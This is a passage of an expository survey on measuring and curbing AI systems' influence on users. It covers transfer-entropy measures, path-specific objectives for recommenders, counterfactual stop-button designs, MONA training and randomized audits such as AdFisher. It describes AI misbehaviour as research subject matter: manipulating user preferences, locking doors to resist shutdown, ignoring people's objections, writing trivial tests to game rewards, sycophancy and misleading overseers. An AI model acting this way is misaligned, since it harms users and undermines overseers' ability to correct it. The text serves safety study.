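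But this measure can fail badly as a test for forbidden influence. Suppose 70% of users vote as an assistant recommends and 30% do the opposite. If it recommends candidate A to everyone, A wins 70 to 30, and if it recommends B, B wins by the same margin. The uncertainty about a user's vote is 0.88 bits either way. So if the assistant currently recommends A to everyone, the causal information gain is zero, even though the recommendation decides the election.

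The result is even stranger if the assistant learns which users are contrarians and recommends B to them and A to everyone else. Everyone then votes for A, which leaves no uncertainty. An experimenter who set the recommendations without knowing who the contrarians were would bring back 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The gain would be −0.88 bits, because it measures changes in uncertainty rather than changes in what people do. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that the gain can be negative.

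All three measures require either real interventions or a causal diagram detailed enough to predict what interventions would do. A randomized experiment can supply the interventions, if the auditor can run one. Liang derived an alternative flow that is provably zero whenever one component's evolution doesn't depend on another, but the derivation starts from the equations that govern the system, and nobody has such equations for voters.

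### Influence or similarity on social media

Researchers have mostly used these measures in observational studies of social media. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) describes several examples. Ver Steeg and Galstyan adapted transfer entropy to the topics of tweets to estimate who influenced whom on Twitter. Kiddle and colleagues used it to build networks showing how users affected the toxicity of each other's posts. Ding and colleagues used Granger causality to show that growing differences in how broadcasters framed the same keywords predicted later polarization on social media.

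A forecast of this kind can be useful even if broadcasters didn't cause the polarization. Inferring influence is much harder. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates why with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Ian jumps off a bridge after Joey does, Joey may have inspired him (contagion), the two may have become friends through a shared love of thrills (homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties), or the bridge may have been collapsing under both of them.

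In their model, each person has an unobserved trait that affects both whom they befriend and how they behave. Joey's past behavior is evidence about Joey's trait. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's trait is evidence about Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. So Joey's behavior helps predict Ian's whether or not it affects him. Conditioning on Ian's previous behavior doesn't remove this dependence in general, and neither does assuming all relationships are linear.

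The same problem arises when people choose a chatbot that suits them. Suppose a user's political leaning never changes, the slant of the chatbot she picks has a 90% chance of matching it, and each of her weekly posts independently has a 90% chance of reflecting it. Given her last post, the chatbot's slant still provides about 0.09 bits of information about her next one, even if she ignores everything it writes. A longer history of her posts would reduce this figure by revealing her leaning more precisely, but it would help much less with a new issue she hasn't posted about.

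Shalizi and Thomas also tested a method researchers had used to get around this problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, contagion should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so researchers had treated an asymmetry in the data as evidence of contagion. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network without contagion and still found the asymmetry. It can appear when people named as friends differ systematically in some trait from those who name them, and the trait's effect on behavior depends on its level.

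Richer data can help if it captures the right traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues, who matched instant-messaging users on 46 characteristics to estimate how an online service spread between friends. Their estimate of contagion would still include the effect of any unmeasured trait that influenced both friendship and adoption. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends tend to share an environment, and that available network data are highly unlikely to include enough of the relevant traits.

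Contagion becomes identifiable if researchers observe either the parts of the trait that affect behavior or the parts that affect who is connected to whom. Observing the second may sometimes be feasible for AI systems, because if software decides which message each user sees, the operator can log every input to that decision. An outside researcher could never do this for a friendship. However, the log wouldn't include the user's reasons for choosing that assistant.

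### Measuring influence in conversation

Goodall and colleagues developed a version of transfer entropy for text. A language model predicts one speaker's words twice, first with access to the other speaker's earlier messages and then with a mask that blocks the model's attention to them. The semantic transfer entropy is the average improvement in prediction per word when the model has access to those messages.

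The researchers applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The flow averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) from persuader to listener and 0.05 bits in the other direction. The flow from the persuader was the larger of the two in 98% of conversations. But it was lower when persuaders used some of the strategies labeled in the data, such as telling personal stories or establishing their credibility. The researchers point out that this doesn't make those strategies ineffective, since a story may move a listener without making her next words more predictable. They also didn't establish a link between the measure and donations. They considered the donation data unsuitable for a correlation analysis because 61% of donations didn't change.

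A question can also make the words of an answer predictable without changing anyone's mind. The therapy sessions in the study show that more flow doesn't necessarily mean more successful influence. In motivational interviewing, where the therapist is supposed to draw out the client's own reasons to change, the flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones.

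Another of their experiments used 3,000 conversations that OpenAI's GPT-5-nano generated between two agents, each prompted to be mentally flexible or rigid. Flexible speakers produced more outgoing flow than rigid ones, 0.52 against 0.46 on average. But the listener's flexibility had no independent effect. That would be surprising if the measure captured persuasion, because a rigid listener should be harder to influence.

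The researchers allow a causal interpretation only if the conversation's statistical behavior is stable, no hidden factor drives both speakers, and the language model predicts the text well. An auditor of a political chatbot would struggle to rule out hidden factors, since the user's views shape both her prompts and her later behavior.

### Simulated users, robots and groups of agents

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) modeled a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings as one system. Each of the three had two possible states, which for the person were good and poor knowledge of a task. The person learned by trial and error which prompts to use. In one setup, transfer entropy ran mostly from the person to the chatbot, and the researchers called the chatbot's behavior parasitic.

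Hu-Bolz and Stovold built much of that asymmetry into the simulation. The weight controlling the chatbot's influence on the person was 0.1 in this setup and 6.0 in the setups with strong coupling. The result shows that transfer entropy can recover a known imbalance in a simple system, but not that ChatGPT is a parasite. They say that they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data. A rule against influencing users would also do little to restrict the simulated parasite, because it barely affects the person.

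Researchers can measure something closer to causal influence when they control the agent's actions. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) measured whether a robot arm could affect an object in a given situation, using the mutual information between the arm's action and the object's next state when the actions are random. They proved that this measure is closely related to Janzing and colleagues' causal strength. In a simulated pick-and-place task, it ranked a situation with influence above one without it about 97% of the time.

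The measure doesn't identify which actions made a difference. An arm that moves away from an object within reach still counts as having influence, because a different action would have moved the object. The measure therefore suits a rule about what an AI can affect better than a rule about what it does affect. It also relies on a neural network that predicts the object's next position from the arm's action, and predicting how a voter will respond to a paragraph is far harder.

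Groups of language-model agents are easier to study than groups of people because researchers can rerun a conversation with one message removed. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures influence between agents by deleting the sending agent's message or blocking the receiving agent's attention to it. The study also tested influence without words by writing the sending agent's internal state directly into the receiving agent's computation. Across three pairs of models, this reproduced at most about 11% of the written message's effect.

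Those experiments can show that a message changed an agent's answer, which transfer entropy from a log cannot. But they could block attention in only 8 of 32 layers in Qwen, compared with all the attention layers in Llama and Gemma, so they couldn't block every route the message could take in Qwen. An agent changing its answer after reading a message is also weak evidence of how the same message would affect a person.

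It is difficult to test whether a measured transfer entropy is larger than chance when the agents are still learning. A common test is to shuffle one of the series many times and check whether the original transfer entropy exceeds the values computed from the shuffled data. If two unconnected agents both improve during training, their behavior can drift together. Shuffling destroys that shared drift, so the test can suggest influence where there is none. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem. A chatbot that its developer keeps updating during an election campaign would present a similar problem, because public opinion is changing at the same time.

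The October 2026 study by LuValle and colleagues used simulated interventions instead of observational data. They ran 2,000 combinations of cellular-automaton rules, with one rule governing a small region that represented an agent and another governing its environment. They randomly either flipped one cell or left it alone, then tracked which other cells changed. In a deterministic system, each affected cell carries exactly 1 bit about whether the flip happened, and unaffected cells carry none. All the affected cells together still carry only 1 bit, so adding up their scores would overstate the information transmitted.

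Averaging can also mislead. Suppose that in half of all cases the agent affects the environment without being affected by it, and in the other half the reverse is true. The study's measure of two-way influence, calculated from the averages, could still be as high as 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, although influence never runs both ways in the same case. An auditor who averaged over a chatbot's users could likewise find two-way influence when it runs only one way for each user.

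LuValle and colleagues tested cellular automata and a simple simulated controller, not a trained AI system. They also built pairs of controllers that had identical information measurements, even though one controller in each pair succeeded at its task and the other failed. A news assistant that corrects users' mistakes about a candidate could likewise have the same measurement in bits as one that introduces them.

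## Recommenders trained to ignore their effect on preferences

The measures so far try to quantify an AI's influence on people. Another approach is to train the AI so that it gains nothing from influencing them. Much of this work concerns recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. Users with predictable tastes are easier to please, so a system trained to maximize clicks may learn to make their tastes more predictable. If its training score did not depend on the changes in taste it caused, it would have no incentive to cause them.

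### Drawing an agent's incentives

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find an agent's incentives. Besides ordinary causal arrows, these diagrams have arrows into the agent's decision, which show what the agent knows when it decides. In the researchers' recommender example, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

The exact definition of an instrumental control incentive imagines that the agent could choose its effect on one variable, X, separately from its other effects. Let U be the utility, π* an optimal policy and pa what the agent observes. Write U with the subscript X_d for the utility if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually makes. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

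$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa].$$

Suppose a news assistant shows a moderate voter one article a day for two days and earns a point for every minute she reads. As a moderate, she reads a balanced article for 5 minutes and a partisan one for 4. Reading a partisan article today makes her a partisan by tomorrow, and partisans read partisan articles for 10 minutes. The assistant chooses only today's article, and tomorrow she gets whichever kind she will read longer. Showing a balanced article today leads to 5 + 5 = 10 points and showing a partisan one leads to 4 + 10 = 14, so the partisan article is optimal.

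If the article is still the partisan one but she has the views she would have had after the balanced one, the total falls to 4 + 5 = 9 points, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over her views. If instead only her vote is changed to what it would have been after the balanced article, the total stays at 14, so the assistant has no such incentive over her vote.

The graphical test uses only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues proved that the incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the utility, and that if there is such a chain, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive. A design with the chain may still lack the incentive. If partisans read every article for 5 minutes, for example, the diagram above would be the same but there would be no incentive. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing it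 requires knowing the causal relationships.

The chain must start at the decision because an agent has an instrumental control incentive over something only if its decisions can affect it. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass, but he has no such incentive because none of his decisions affect the weather.

Everitt and colleagues proposed breaking the chain between opinions and utility by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. The posts would still affect the user's opinions, but the recommender would gain nothing from that. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in the paper's sense of intent, only if a chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The change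 therefore also rules out the recommender intentionally influencing the user's opinions in that sense.

### Scoring the agent as if the user had not changed

Path-specific objectives extend this idea to agents that act over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the score as follows:

1. The designer divides the state of the world into a delicate part Z, such as a user's political views, and a robust part S that the agent may freely influence.
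2. The designer picks a default action ā and assumes a policy for the agent's later steps.
3. The designer estimates Z_ā, the values the delicate part would take if the agent chose the default action.
4. Each possible action a then earns the utility it would bring with the delicate part held at those values:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big].$$

If the default is the balanced article, the partisan article in the example now scores 9 instead of 14, because tomorrow's reading is scored as though the voter were still a moderate. The balanced article scores 10, so the assistant chooses it. If she later becomes a partisan for some other reason, the assistant can show her partisan articles, but it has no incentive to change her views.

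A designer might prefer this to a better reward function for several reasons. People may not agree on which political views are better, or may think it wrong for a company to rank them. A penalty may be unenforceable. For example, if the protected variable is the code that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the code no longer faces the penalty. Influence may also be illegal, since an agent that deliberately moves the price of an asset in either direction may be committing market manipulation.

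Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default. The most principled is to simulate how the user would change under a policy the designer trusts. A simpler way is to assume a rule for how her views change on their own, and the simplest is to assume they don't change. Each method removes the incentive only if its estimate doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. Some earlier proposals against reward tampering are special cases of the simplest method. In these, an agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by altering that function.

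### The ice cream and the river

In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The short path is faster, but a person is standing on it, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the task ends | Reward of 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the task ends |
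| Push the person | The person falls into the river, with no reward | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short path and earns a total of 10. A path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and assumes it stays the same. Under this objective, the short path is worth nothing because the person counts as still standing there, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

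A penalty of 11 for pushing would work equally well here, since pushing would then yield −1. But the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

The researchers also gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. However, the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river. Similarly, a recommender that had accidentally radicalized a user would have no reason to undo the damage, and might keep showing her content that radicals like to read.

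### Less drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A click earned the recommender a reward of 1 and made that type of user more likely to return. Users also became slightly more interested in the topics they saw.

The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best performers replaced the worst. This selection favored recommenders whose users had become predictable. The researchers therefore changed the selection score to treat users' tastes, but not their loyalty to the platform, as delicate. They tried three baselines: the users' original tastes, the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, and a rule under which each user's favorite topic became slightly more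 popular at every step.

Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the one based on random recommendations doing marginally better. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty still changed at about the same rate, as the researchers intended.

But tastes still drifted under all three baselines, and somewhat even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation, seeing a topic always increases interest in it, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. So accuracy alone causes drift, whether or not the recommender gains from the drift.

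An earlier method had the same problem. Krueger and colleagues moved recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender could benefit from the changes it caused. This reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

The experiment is good evidence that the method can remove one cause of drift with little downside. It can't show how much drift would remain among real users, because the researchers chose the rule for how tastes changed.

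### What experiments cannot measure

To score an article this way, a designer has to know how a reader would behave if the article had affected everything except her views. For a single step, two experiments can show this if no hidden factor affects both views and reading. One measures the views people hold after the default article, and the other measures how long people with given views read the article being scored.

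This generally fails over several steps. Suppose an article teaches a voter what a tax bill contains. Her knowledge makes her read more about taxes the next day, which the designer allows. It also changes her political views, which affect what she reads later, and the score is supposed to exclude that effect. So the calculation needs two values of her knowledge at once: what she knows after reading the article, for the allowed route, and what she would have known after reading the default article, for the route through her views. No experiment can put the same person in both conditions.

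Farquhar and colleagues rely on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect when a variable like the user's knowledge lies on both an allowed route and a forbidden one. In a simulation, the designer can compute the variable's value under each condition. Outside a simulation, the designer needs further assumptions about how a person's responses under different conditions are related, though milder assumptions would sometimes give bounds on the effect.

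An estimate of the user's preferences removes the agent's incentive to influence them, even if the estimate is inaccurate, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the agent then optimizes for preferences the user may not have. For example, a recommender built on the assumption that a teenager's tastes will stay fixed for five years would serve her badly.

### What stability has to carry

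A recommender with no incentive to influence users' preferences can still change them as a side effect, so safety also depends on stability, which means that such side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues compare a system that is easy to manipulate but stable to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

Without stability, the assistant in the news example could still turn the moderate voter into a partisan. If she would read the partisan article for 6 minutes instead of 4, it would score 6 + 5 = 11 under the path-specific objective, against 10 for the balanced article. The assistant would show it to her because she finds it interesting today, and she would become a partisan. Farquhar and colleagues warn more generally that the content that most interests a user may also radicalize her.

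They acknowledge that one example can disprove stability, while proving it seems hard and is always a matter of degree. Stability is a more plausible assumption for something engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. Assuming that political views are stable means assuming much of what an auditor would want to find out. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, later defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable even as a side effect.

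### When another variable carries the same information

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised the more serious objection that an agent may act as if it were manipulating the protected variable even after the designer has removed the incentive to do so. Their example is a mobile game whose operator wants players to buy expensive items. A matchmaking AI can pair a new player with a stronger opponent who carries such an item. The new player loses, concludes that the item is the key to winning, and buys it.

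To stop this, the designer rewards the AI for the purchases it would expect if the player still ranked the items as she did before the match. This works if the AI is choosing between an opponent with a longsword and one with an equally good but flashier and more expensive sword. The player learns that swords are useful from either opponent. With her original ranking, she would buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by picking the opponent with the flashier sword.

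It can fail if the expensive item is a mace, because fighting an opponent with a mace also teaches the player how to use one. Her knowledge of the game then changes along with her ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Her ranking of the items | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equal, as before | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
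| Mace | Mace | Equal, as before | Never observed |

The AI needs the last row to calculate its reward, but has data only on the first two. Those data fit two models equally well, one in which the ranking determines the purchase and one in which knowledge does. Under the second model, resetting the ranking changes nothing, so the AI predicts that the player will buy the mace and matches her with the opponent who carries it, just as it would without the safeguard.

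The two cases differ in the mutual information between the player's ranking and her knowledge. If the AI tries both opponents equally often, this is 0 bits in the sword case and 1 bit in the mace case. In the mace case, her knowledge still contains all the information the designer removed by resetting the ranking.

More data would help if some players learned to use the mace without changing their ranking. But Armstrong and Gorman point out that such players may be unusual. One might be an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then treat every player according to that artist's behavior.

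Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had briefly warned about this in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, the work Armstrong and Gorman were criticizing. The warning was that the absence of an incentive means something in practice only if no variables act as "proxies" for one another. In reply to the criticism, the researchers agreed that an agent without a control incentive might still influence a variable as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The researchers accepted that there might be subtleties there.

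Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) had presented a similar method, in which an agent plans inside a world model that deliberately differs from the real world. Holtman gave a different reply, arguing that the game's designer could reset the player's knowledge as well as her ranking, along with any other variable that carried the same information. Each addition would make the AI less able to increase purchases. He noted that, with enough additions, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

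This answers the objection for a game, but much less well for news. A voter's knowledge of a candidate shares much information with her opinion of him, and a news assistant is supposed to affect her knowledge. If the designer protects only her opinion, the assistant may use her knowledge as a proxy for it, but protecting both means the assistant gets no credit for informing her.

Holtman still thought the method useful and gave an example. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves if she ignores one. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the score is calculated as if her opinion of pandas never changes, the panda posts score 0.66 clicks and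 the system chooses cats.

But Holtman warned that if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change no matter which post the system chooses. He also doubted that a real site could accurately estimate a user's original opinions from clicks. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from users who each saw only one post. Holtman agreed that this could work, but it would leave the site with far less data and might make its recommendations much worse.

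### A shutdown button that ignores the AI's influence

In 2021, a blogger who writes as tailcalled applied similar reasoning to an AI's shutdown button in *Stop button*. The AI's utility is

$$u=B_s+V_f.$$

Here B_s measures whether the AI gets shut down in a simulated world where people try to press the button, and V_f measures how well the AI does its ordinary task in a simulated world where nobody tries to press it. Both simulations fix what people want, whatever the AI does.

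The AI would lower B_s by blocking the button and V_f by pressing it itself. Frightening or charming people would not help it, because their wishes never change in response. The AI behaves as though a coin flip had decided whether people want to stop it, and it learns the result by watching them.

The post acknowledges several defects. The AI might build an elaborate system to monitor whether people want to press the button. It would also have no reason to make sure that shutting it down stopped anything it had already set in motion, so any drones it had sent out could carry on without it.

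Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, asked what would happen if people wanted to stop the AI because of something it had done. Their wish would have an ordinary cause, unlike the wishes in training, so the AI might conclude that the wish didn't count and lock the doors. The blogger replied that the AI could not directly tell the difference and would shut down before it saw much evidence. But in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the blogger accepted that the argument strongly challenged using the method for anything more complex than a stop button.

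That post gives the example of an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, a random draw decides which food people want, and they mention their preference at random moments. The AI earns a reward for serving that food, so it has a reason to listen to people but not to persuade them. In reality, people object to a dish right after the AI suggests it. One such objection could be a coincidence, but after a long series of them, the better explanation is that people are reacting to the AI. The AI would then have no reason to respect what people say, because it did so only when their words were evidence about the random draw.

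Such coincidences also occur in training, but each further bit of human reaction halves the share of episodes that contain them. If an objection happens to follow a suggestion half the time, ten such coincidences in a row occur in one episode out of 1,024, and twenty in about one in a million. What the AI does in those episodes hardly affects its average training score, so it could learn to ignore people in them with almost no penalty, even though those are the episodes that resemble real life.

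A stop button may avoid this problem because it needs only one bit. If the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, even if that person later changes her mind, it never sees a long series of reactions, whereas a news assistant sees such a series in every conversation. The blogger considered training the AI for the worst case instead of the average, but the worst cases would probably be extreme and unhelpful. The blogger also considered making the simulated people more realistic, but most ways of doing this would give the AI back some control over what people want.

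Carey's thesis takes another approach to shutdown, proving that an AI will not harm its human overseer if the AI is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the overseer's vigilance, and a manipulative AI might try to distract the overseer.

### Short-sighted training and limits on drift

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the graphical test to analyze an AI that learns only from the score for its current step. Ordinary training gives an agent control incentives over all later states and rewards. With this short-sighted training, no chain of arrows runs from the current action to later scores, so those incentives disappear. To make the agent plan ahead, an overseer gives extra reward for actions that look useful for the future. This extra reward must not depend on the action's actual consequences, or the incentives would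 return.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Short-sighted training produced lower measured rewards but much better programs, as judged by tests the model hadn't written.

A news assistant trained this way would have no incentive to make a voter partisan today so that she reads more tomorrow. It could still have an incentive to flatter her if that raised the current answer's score, and it could have an incentive to mislead the overseer whose approval it needs. The researchers say their method doesn't fix sycophancy within a single response. They also didn't recommend it for AI systems in early 2025, because it might prevent an AI from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

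*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that any one objective will solve the problem. It compares eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change, partly because of the AI. Each definition either risks influence the person wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its own task before acting and revises it as it works. People can check the diagram, which might reveal a causal chain through a protected variable. But drawing the diagram doesn't change the agent's training, so any incentive from that training would remain.

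In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose directly limiting the effect on users' preferences. They would measure how far a user's preferences drift from where a baseline policy would have taken them, and cap the drift at each step and in total. The cap on total drift matters because a shift of 0.1 points a week, on a 100-point scale, adds up to more than 5 points in a year.

Such a cap applies to side effects too, so it doesn't depend on stability. But it requires someone to measure preferences, and Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form preferences when they are asked about them. The wording, order and framing of the questions can change the answers. An operator enforcing a cap on political drift would therefore have to ask users of the assistant and users of the baseline the same questions in the same way, and even then the survey might change the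 views it was meant to measure.

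## Auditing a black box by randomized experiment

The operator of a news assistant can inspect its training objective and log everything it writes. An outside auditor can usually only type questions and read the answers. In 2014, Tschantz and colleagues faced a similar limit when they studied how Google used data about its visitors, because they could only browse websites and see which ads appeared. The usual ways of checking for noninterference, the rule that one party's inputs never change what another party sees, required access to the program. They proved that an outsider can never be certain whether noninterference holds, but showed that ordinary experimental methods can still provide strong evidence of information flow.

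### Why an outsider can never be certain

The auditor controls some of the system's inputs and sees some of its outputs, but can't look inside the system or return it to an earlier state. A software tester with a copy of a program can run it twice from the same starting point, but an auditor can't do this with Google, because each experiment becomes part of the system's history.

The first theorem is that any black-box method that ever reports interference is unsound, meaning that it would also report interference in some system that has none. Suppose a method reports interference after observing a system's outputs for a series of inputs. A second system could ignore its inputs and play back the same outputs. The method would observe the same inputs and outputs, so it would wrongly report interference in the second system too.

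The second theorem is that any method that ever reports noninterference is also unsound, provided there are at least two high inputs and two low outputs. Here the imagined system behaves just like the original on the inputs the auditor tried, but would have given a different output if the first high input had been different. Similarly, a news assistant could treat every test user fairly and still slant its answers for anyone who types a phrase no auditor thought of.

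Both theorems hold even if the auditor sees every input and output, but they show only that the auditor can't be certain. A recording would be very unlikely to match the auditor's inputs every time by chance, and the auditor can use statistics to calculate how unlikely.

### Interference as a causal effect

The third theorem, the link between interference and causal effect mentioned earlier, allows the auditor to use statistics. Formally, a system has probabilistic interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence ℓ of low inputs, there are two sequences of high inputs h₁ and h₂ such that

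$$P(\text{low outputs}\mid do(h_1),do(\ell))\neq P(\text{low outputs}\mid do(h_2),do(\ell)).$$

To prove this, Tschantz and colleagues modeled the machine causally, with a variable for each input and output at each time step. In ordinary use, what people type may depend on what the machine showed them earlier. An intervention removes that dependence by setting the inputs from outside, so the outputs have the same distribution as when the machine is fed that sequence. The inequality is then a violation of probabilistic noninterference in different notation, so a valid statistical test for a causal effect is also a test for interference.

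The low inputs must be the same in both cases, but an auditor can't hold fixed what advertisers send to Google. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treated Google and its advertisers as one system, so that messages between them became internal. This makes the experiment possible, but any interference it finds is a property of the combined system.

### Random assignment and the permutation test

Tschantz and colleagues use the example of a drug that may kill mice to explain the logic of an experiment. Each mouse is one of four types: it dies either way, survives either way, dies only if treated, or survives only if treated. Nobody can observe a mouse's type, because each mouse either gets the drug or doesn't.

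Suppose a scientist randomly gives a drug to five of ten mice, and those five die while the others live. If the drug is harmless, the same five mice would have died without it, and the scientist happened to pick exactly those five. There are 252 ways to choose five mice out of ten, so the chance of that is 1 in 252.

A permutation test applies this reasoning to any outcome. The auditor lists the n outcomes y with the treated group first and picks a statistic s, such as the difference between the two groups' averages. She then reshuffles the outcomes in every possible way π and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one:

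$$p=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\mathbb{1}\big[s(y)\le s(\pi(y))\big].$$

If the treatment does nothing, every shuffle is equally likely, so a small p is evidence of an effect. Very small experiments can't produce a small p. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an earlier study of Google's ads compared only three browser profiles, so its p could not fall below 1/6.

The permutation test has the advantage of not assuming that the units are independent. Simulated Google users aren't independent, since they draw on the same pool of ads. When Tschantz and colleagues compared groups that had received identical treatment, a chi-squared test, which assumes independence, produced 12 significant differences, while each of the permutation tests produced one.

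The choice of statistic also matters. In another experiment, some simulated users visited car websites, and the experimenters looked for car-related words in the ads that followed. Counting the ads that contained such words gave a significant result in 18 of 20 data sets, but recording only whether each user saw any such ad gave a significant result in none of them. A negative result may therefore mean only that the auditor measured the wrong thing. To show that a system has noninterference, the auditor would have to try every statistic on every sequence of inputs.

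### Gender and job ads

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) applied the method in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, using a tool called AdFisher. It simulates users with browsers that have no history, randomly assigns them to treatments and collects the ads they see.

In its best-known experiment, AdFisher ran 1,000 simulated users in blocks of ten. It set the gender of half the users in each block to male and the other half to female on Google's Ad Settings page. All of them visited 100 employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* site. Because ads change from hour to hour, the permutation test reshuffled users only within blocks, whose members had run at the same time.

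Rather than guess in advance which ads would differ, the researchers trained a classifier on 900 of the users to tell the two groups apart by their ads, then tested it on the other 100. It was right 93% of the time, and the permutation test gave a p below 0.00005 after correction for multiple experiments. The ads that best identified the male group were for a coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

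When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, these ads had almost disappeared. They appeared 48 times, always to the male group, but the classifier did little better than chance. The first result is still strong evidence of interference in May 2014, but it doesn't establish a lasting pattern.

It also doesn't show who was responsible. The advertiser may have asked Google to favor men or targeted interests more common among men, or Google's software may have learned that men were more likely to click. Any of these could have produced the same counts, and the researchers could not see the messages between Google and its advertisers. They noted that the companies have enough information to investigate each other.

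Experiments with AdFisher also showed that a system can use data that it doesn't disclose to users. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw ads for one rehabilitation center more than 3,300 times, while the control group never saw them. Yet the Ad Settings page, which was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them, listed no interests for either group.

### Trials with people

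To audit an AI's influence on people, the experimenter randomly assigns people instead of browsers. The AI's messages are the treatment, and the protected variable, such as a vote, is the outcome. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes such work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. She defines influence as convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. A randomized trial can estimate the average size of such effects. Gausen considers trials the gold standard because automated tests of a model's writing don't measure how people respond to it.

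*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with a combined sample of 76,977. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues and measured their effects against a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.6 points for the August 2024 version. Prompting models to supply facts and evidence, instead of just telling them to be persuasive, raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

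These differences create the same attribution problem as Google's ads, because the model, its later training and its prompt jointly produce the effect. A developer may build a model that persuades very little by default, and a campaign may then write a prompt that makes it persuasive. But the auditor of a chatbot can sometimes separate these contributions by randomizing the prompt too, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

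Other trials measured actions. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked with a model about a real petition or a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second, and neither was statistically significant. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures.

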